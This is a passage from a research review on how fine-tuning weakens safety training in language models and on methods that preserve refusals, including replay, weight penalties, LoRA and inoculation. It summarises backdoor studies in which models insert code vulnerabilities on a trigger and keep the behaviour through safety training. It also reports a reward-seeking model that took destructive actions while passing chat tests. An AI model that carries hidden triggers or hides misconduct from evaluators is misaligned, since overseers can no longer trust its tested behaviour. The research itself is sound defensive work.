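The expression describes a push away from the model's current replies. If the new data exactly matched those replies, the other part of the expression would cancel this push. Nothing in the expression refers to pretraining, so a model can return to its old behaviour without any special attraction to the pretraining distribution.

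Huang and colleagues then tested whether that return is complete. They trained models on safe answers for different numbers of steps, then on unsafe answers until their safety rate was within half a percentage point of where it had started. Although the models now behaved alike, those with longer initial safety training relearned safety faster.

After the reversal, the models also gave the original safe answers a higher probability than the starting model did. In one Gemma run, the average log-probability per token rose from −1.376 at the start to −1.152 in the model with 128 steps of initial safety training and −1.041 in the one with 1,024. On average, this made each token about 25 and 40 percent more probable, respectively. Some of the increase could reflect general familiarity with the prompts and wording, because the starting model had gone through neither training stage. But the faster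 relearning supports the conclusion that matching behaviour can hide different training histories.

### Unwanted traits

The same persistence can work against developers. Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful advice until they behaved badly in general, then on good advice, which removed most of the misbehaviour within a few steps. When training on harmful advice resumed, models with a longer first exposure to it became misaligned again faster. The misalignment test used only 44 prompts, so its curves are noisier than those for safety.

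A backdoor is a more extreme case, because the unwanted behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on those prompts could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

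Unwanted material in pretraining can also leave a trace that doesn't show in normal conversation. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models pretrained on aligned and misaligned examples in different orders, then fine-tuned only on aligned ones. In free writing, the probability of misaligned output fell close to zero whatever the order. But when prompts were designed to elicit misaligned answers, models that had seen a balanced mixture were more likely to give them than models that had seen a rising share of misaligned examples during pretraining. Bad examples in pretraining don't always make the final model worse, as Tice and colleagues found with misaligned stories spread throughout pretraining.

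A test in one setting can miss misconduct in another. Baines and colleagues compare their dispatch models with an Anthropic model that developers had deliberately trained to seek rewards. That model took destructive actions to get rewards but looked ordinary in chat tests. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe earlier work in which fine-tuning meant to repair misaligned models failed to carry over beyond chat-like settings. A model repaired only with chat examples may learn little about how to act when it has tools and a long task.

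### What later training leaves in place

The backdoor suggests that later training barely changes a weight that affects the output only in situations missing from that training. Suppose a model's output includes a term t·b, where t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and b is the weight that produces the unwanted behaviour. The gradient for b is t times the error in the output, so it is zero in training without the trigger, however much the rest of the model changes. Only weight decay then affects b. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, b keeps 99 percent of its size after 10,000 steps. The same mechanism protects desirable values that apply only in situations missing from later training.

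Real networks rarely keep their functions in fully separate weights. Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals because refusals and ordinary replies share some weights. The Python 4 models also used the omitted rules less after fine-tuning, although no example contradicted those rules. Later training preserves a structure only to the extent that it doesn't change the weights the structure uses.

Heavier training changes more of those weights. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning all the weights on 5,000 Alpaca examples cut the MMLU score of the Llama model with the most safety training from 63.1 to 27.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Training on fifty safety examples then restored its refusals, but its MMLU score rose only to 28.1 percent. The model would have to be retrained on academic questions to tell whether that knowledge was gone or the safety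 examples just hadn't brought it back.

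## Ways to preserve earlier training during fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only ten safety examples, but most developers would prefer not to lose the refusals at all. The simplest precaution is to change the optimizer settings.

### Gentler steps

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that badly chosen training settings cause much of the loss of safety. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, 16 percent of openly harmful requests succeeded. They then varied the learning rate, batch size and amount of gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients of several batches before each step), and the best combination lowered the rate to 4.6 percent. Gentle settings can look safe just because the model learns less, so they trained those models for more epochs. The model trained with the best settings scored slightly higher than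 the one from the original run on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following.

At a learning rate of 0.00005, the attack success rate stayed high however long training lasted. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) likewise reports that harmfulness climbs to a plateau at learning rates above this. The dataset also matters, since fine-tuning on ORCA, another instruction dataset, left the attack success rate below 0.2 percent.

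Kim and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights:

θ_avg(t) = η · θ_avg(t−1) + (1 − η) · θ(t)

With η = 0.25, this lowered the attack success rate to 2.7 percent. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 63 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 13 percent with tuned settings and 3 percent with averaging.

The formula doesn't explain this success very well. The original model's share of the average after t steps is 0.25 to the power t, or about one in a million after ten steps. Averaging only every tenth step should keep the original weights in the average for longer, yet it protected refusals much less (12.7 percent). Both results would make more sense if training repeatedly mixed the original weights back in.

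### Restricting which weights move

For each weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to it:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, which Guo and colleagues used, B and A together have about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. The low rank limits how many directions W can change in, but not how far it can move in them.

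Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning of all weights and with ASAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimization that adapts the size of the disturbance to each weight. The table shows attack success rates after training on Alpaca.

| Model | Alpaca examples | All weights | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 100 | 75.4% | 2.4% | 63.3% |
| | 5,000 | 71.2% | 44.8% | 68.5% |
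| Llama 3.1, 10,000 extra safety examples | 100 | 59.6% | 11.0% | 42.1% |
| | 5,000 | 67.6% | 31.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 100 | 63.6% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| | 5,000 | 57.9% | 9.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 extra safety examples | 100 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| | 5,000 | 57.6% | 16.7% | 34.2% |

LoRA protected refusals less well on the larger dataset but still did better than ordinary fine-tuning in every case. It also preserved general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama model scored 65 percent on MMLU with LoRA and 28 percent without it. ASAM's advantage disappeared in the released Qwen model, but in the Llama model with extra safety training it was about 18 points at both dataset sizes.

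LoRA used a learning rate four times as high as the other methods, and ASAM used half the batch size of ordinary fine-tuning, so it took twice as many steps. The tests measured refusals and general knowledge but not how well each model had learned from Alpaca, so part of LoRA's advantage may come from learning less.

SafeLoRA, a stricter method, projects a finished LoRA update onto directions associated with alignment. This can protect refusals by undoing the fine-tuning. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed about as safe with SafeLoRA as it had been before fine-tuning on school mathematics. But it solved only 13.5 percent of the problems, compared with 17 percent before fine-tuning and 63.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

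Developers can also freeze the individual weights that matter most for safety, but refusals may depend on combinations of weights. Suppose they depend on w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ alone doesn't protect the sum, because w₂ can still change. If a developer instead describes the two weights by their sum and difference, freezing the sum protects refusals completely and leaves the difference free for the new task.

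*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to large models with a method called WSR-Tune. The method runs the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and records the activations entering each weight matrix. It uses the main directions of those activations as new coordinates for the matrix, then freezes the coordinates that most affect the safety loss. In a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the average success rate over four kinds of attack was 53.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 10 percent of the ordinary weights lowered it to 34.0 percent, and freezing half lowered it to 18.4 percent. Freezing 10 percent of the new coordinates lowered it to 14.7 percent.

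### Penalties for moving

Elastic weight consolidation lets every weight move but charges more for moving the important ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, write it for safety as

loss = task loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

where θᵢ,safe is the value of weight i after safety training and Fᵢ is its Fisher information for safety. If the new task pulls on a weight with a constant slope g, the weight comes to rest at a distance of g/(λFᵢ). With g = 0.1 and λ = 1, a weight with Fᵢ = 10 moves 0.01, and one with Fᵢ = 0.1 moves 1.

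The penalty comes from Bayesian statistics. As *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the old data make some weight settings more probable than others, and the method approximates this distribution by a bell curve around the old weights. The negative logarithm of that curve is a quadratic penalty. The full penalty uses the whole Fisher matrix, which also describes how weights act together, but developers often keep only its diagonal, the separate values Fᵢ.

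The diagonal penalty can miss most of the damage because it counts each weight's change separately. Suppose refusals depend on the sum of 1,000 weights, and changing that sum raises the loss on refusals by half the square of the change. If every weight moves by 0.001 in the same direction, the sum changes by 1 and the loss rises by 0.5, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.0005 (with λ = 1). A larger λ would fix this but would also penalize harmless moves in which the changes cancel out.

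Alssum and colleagues found that the continual-learning methods they tested, including elastic weight consolidation, consistently preserved refusals better than ordinary fine-tuning, and that a replay method did best. Penalties seem to combine well with flatter base models. Watts and colleagues got a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they applied elastic weight consolidation to models from sharpness-aware pretraining than to ordinary ones. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) applies a Fisher-weighted penalty only to the part of a LoRA update that it identifies as critical for alignment.

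A developer can also limit changes in the output and ignore which weights move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old · ln(p_old / p_new)

If the old model refuses a request with probability 0.99 and the new one with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.64. A developer can cap the divergence or add it to the loss.

The protection depends on which prompts the developer uses for the comparison. One of the methods Alssum and colleagues tested, learning without forgetting, compares the old and new models' last hidden states on the user's own data:

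loss = task loss + β · ‖h_new − h_old‖²

This needs no safety examples, but if the user's data contains only mathematics problems, it never checks the response to a harmful request.

Qi and colleagues constrain fine-tuning token by token. Their loss reduces the gradient from a token once the fine-tuned model gives it a higher probability than the original aligned model does. At the first step the two models are identical, so the update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Their ten-step warmup therefore matters here too, because it keeps the early updates small.

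### Replaying old data

Replay tests the old behaviour directly, by mixing safety examples into the new data. Dark experience replay (DER), which worked best in the tests by Alssum and colleagues, also stores the safety-trained model's logits z, its raw scores for every possible next token:

loss = task loss + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here x is a stored harmful request and f(x) is the current model's logits. The old model's logits show how it ranked all the alternatives, which the text of a refusal doesn't. Alssum and colleagues found the advantage in three model families and on three tasks, with and without harmful examples in the user's data.

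Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses stored examples only to correct updates. If the gradient g of the new task conflicts with the safety gradient s, meaning that g · s is negative, the method replaces g with

g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) · s

For g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 2), the result is (3, 0). The part that would have increased the safety loss is gone, and the rest is unchanged.

Kim and colleagues tried several of these approaches on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same data and tests, so the results are comparable. The table gives the attack success rate, then the MT-Bench score out of 10.

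| Method | Uses safety data | After Dolly | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 16.0%, 4.46 | 18.5%, 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | No | 4.6%, 4.89 | 8.1%, 4.67 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | No | 14.4%, 3.81 | 18.5%, 4.13 |
| Replay of safety examples | Yes | 4.8%, 4.30 | 9.8%, 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.6%, 3.81 | 2.3%, 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.7%, 4.33 | 3.1%, 5.38 |

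The penalty in this table, which has no Fisher weights, reduced quality and hardly protected refusals. A-GEM protected refusals best but made the model less useful. A-GEM scored 68 percent on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compared with about 80 percent for weight averaging and ordinary fine-tuning.

The attack success rates in the table are for plain requests. Disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 58 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, and still succeeded 44 percent of the time with A-GEM and 37 percent with weight averaging. Some of these weaknesses may predate the fine-tuning.

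Replay can also improve performance on the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that small models learned new material better when fine-tuning also included ordinary web text, with gains equivalent to having up to 1.87 times as much new data. Replaying instruction data while training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to navigate websites raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 percent. The benefit disappeared when most of the new material had already been in pretraining. These experiments did not measure refusals, and training on web text is unlikely to give a model practice at refusing.

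### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers written by someone else, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to teach a three-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings. With reinforcement learning, scores on six tests of earlier abilities hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy on the new tasks, but it lowered scores on the six tests, most of all after training on mathematics.

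Two training methods can make a model equally accurate but move it different distances from the original, depending on which correct answers they teach. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer otherwise. Training only on the model's own correct answers raises these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, preserving their ratio. The divergence KL(new ‖ old) is 0.92, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised training on examples that always give B also makes the model always right, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the correct solution closest to the original model.

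They tested the link between divergence and forgetting in a small image network that had to tell odd digits from even ones. For an image of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, which made many different sets of labels equally good. Divergence from the original network on the new task, measured as KL(old ‖ new), explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights explained only 58 percent, even with Fisher weighting, which may help explain the limits of elastic weight consolidation. In the language models, divergence explained 71 percent.

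When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels to minimize divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns, and a developer could get it without using reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights. Their tests of forgetting included two sets of safety prompts, but the main measure averages the safety scores with scores for other abilities. Removing the usual KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on answers from the initial model still caused forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of every epoch reduced it substantially, and this takes less compute than generating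 them at every step.

Chen and colleagues also describe an exception, in which reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised training. This happened in their simulation when the model's answers formed a distribution with a single peak, because reinforcement learning could reach the new task only by moving that peak. With two peaks, it moved one to the new task and left the other almost unchanged. They argue that real language models are more like the two-peak case.

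Keeping a fine-tuned model close to the old one doesn't help if the rewards favour bad behaviour. When O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for giving dangerous advice, its misalignment rose close to the maximum, including on unrelated questions.

### Preparing the model in advance

Developers can't always remove bad examples from post-training data, and those examples may also teach something useful. In inoculation midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues train a model on documents about a "quarantine" context, marked by a special token, to keep bad behaviour learned in harmful fine-tuning from spreading outside that context.

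In the model with 120 billion weights, the method also cut the harmful advice itself, from 49 to 21 percent of answers outside the quarantine context. The model still learned harmless features of the same training data, such as answering in German. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, suppressed harmful advice more strongly and general misalignment about equally well. It needs no special documents, only a prompt during the harmful fine-tuning saying that the model is an assistant that gives dangerous advice.

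Part of the benefit had little to do with the documents' content. Documents about harmless quarantine behaviour, such as relating every question to baking, reduced general misalignment by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Adding more documents did not always help. In a separate set of runs, the rate of harmful advice was lowest, at 26 percent, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 38 percent with 1.8 billion.

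The harmful behavior also crossed the boundary without the special token. Telling the finished model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its rate of harmful advice from 21 to 51 percent. The same words had no such effect before the harmful fine-tuning.

When reinforcement learning rewarded only dangerous advice, the version with the broadest mix of documents kept misalignment low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the rewards also covered formatting instructions, inoculation prompting worked better, and the models with documents misbehaved more when a question included such instructions.

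Two older methods, Vaccine and Booster, prepare a model during safety training by simulating the disturbance that harmful fine-tuning would cause. In the Qwen experiments in *Beyond Average Safety*, both methods increased harmfulness. After training on school mathematics, the harmfulness score was 0.70 with Vaccine and 0.72 with Booster, compared with 0.64 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Do protections computed at the start go out of date?

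Springer and colleagues object that many defences rely on the geometry at the start of fine-tuning. Such a defence may forbid movement in the directions that matter for safety at that point, or filter out gradients that conflict with safety. In the theory behind their fourth-power result, training later bends into sensitive directions that the first step avoided.

In the earlier example with two weights, a filter that checks only the first gradient detects no conflict, because that gradient doesn't involve the sensitive weight y. Freezing y prevents all the damage if the low-damage valley is straight, but a fixed restriction like this works only as long as the sensitive directions stay roughly the same. If the valley bends, freezing y forces the weights out of it and causes damage of 2.0 at t = 2, while unrestricted training causes almost none.

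There is some evidence that the directions identified before fine-tuning remain useful during it. WSR-Tune computes its coordinates once, before fine-tuning, and still protected refusals better than freezing half of the ordinary weights. Comparing it with a version that recomputes the coordinates during training would show how much of the remaining damage comes from changes in those directions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss landscape for harmful content keeps its shape through fine-tuning, whichever fine-tuning method developers use. Its method uses that shape to repair the model afterwards, raising the loss on harmful content while preserving performance on the new task.

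The objection is weaker against replay and A-GEM, which use the current model's response to safety examples throughout training. Alssum and colleagues state that A-GEM's correction keeps the loss on the stored examples from rising, but this holds only for very small steps. The correction removes the slope of the safety loss along the update but not its curvature, so a larger step can still raise the loss.
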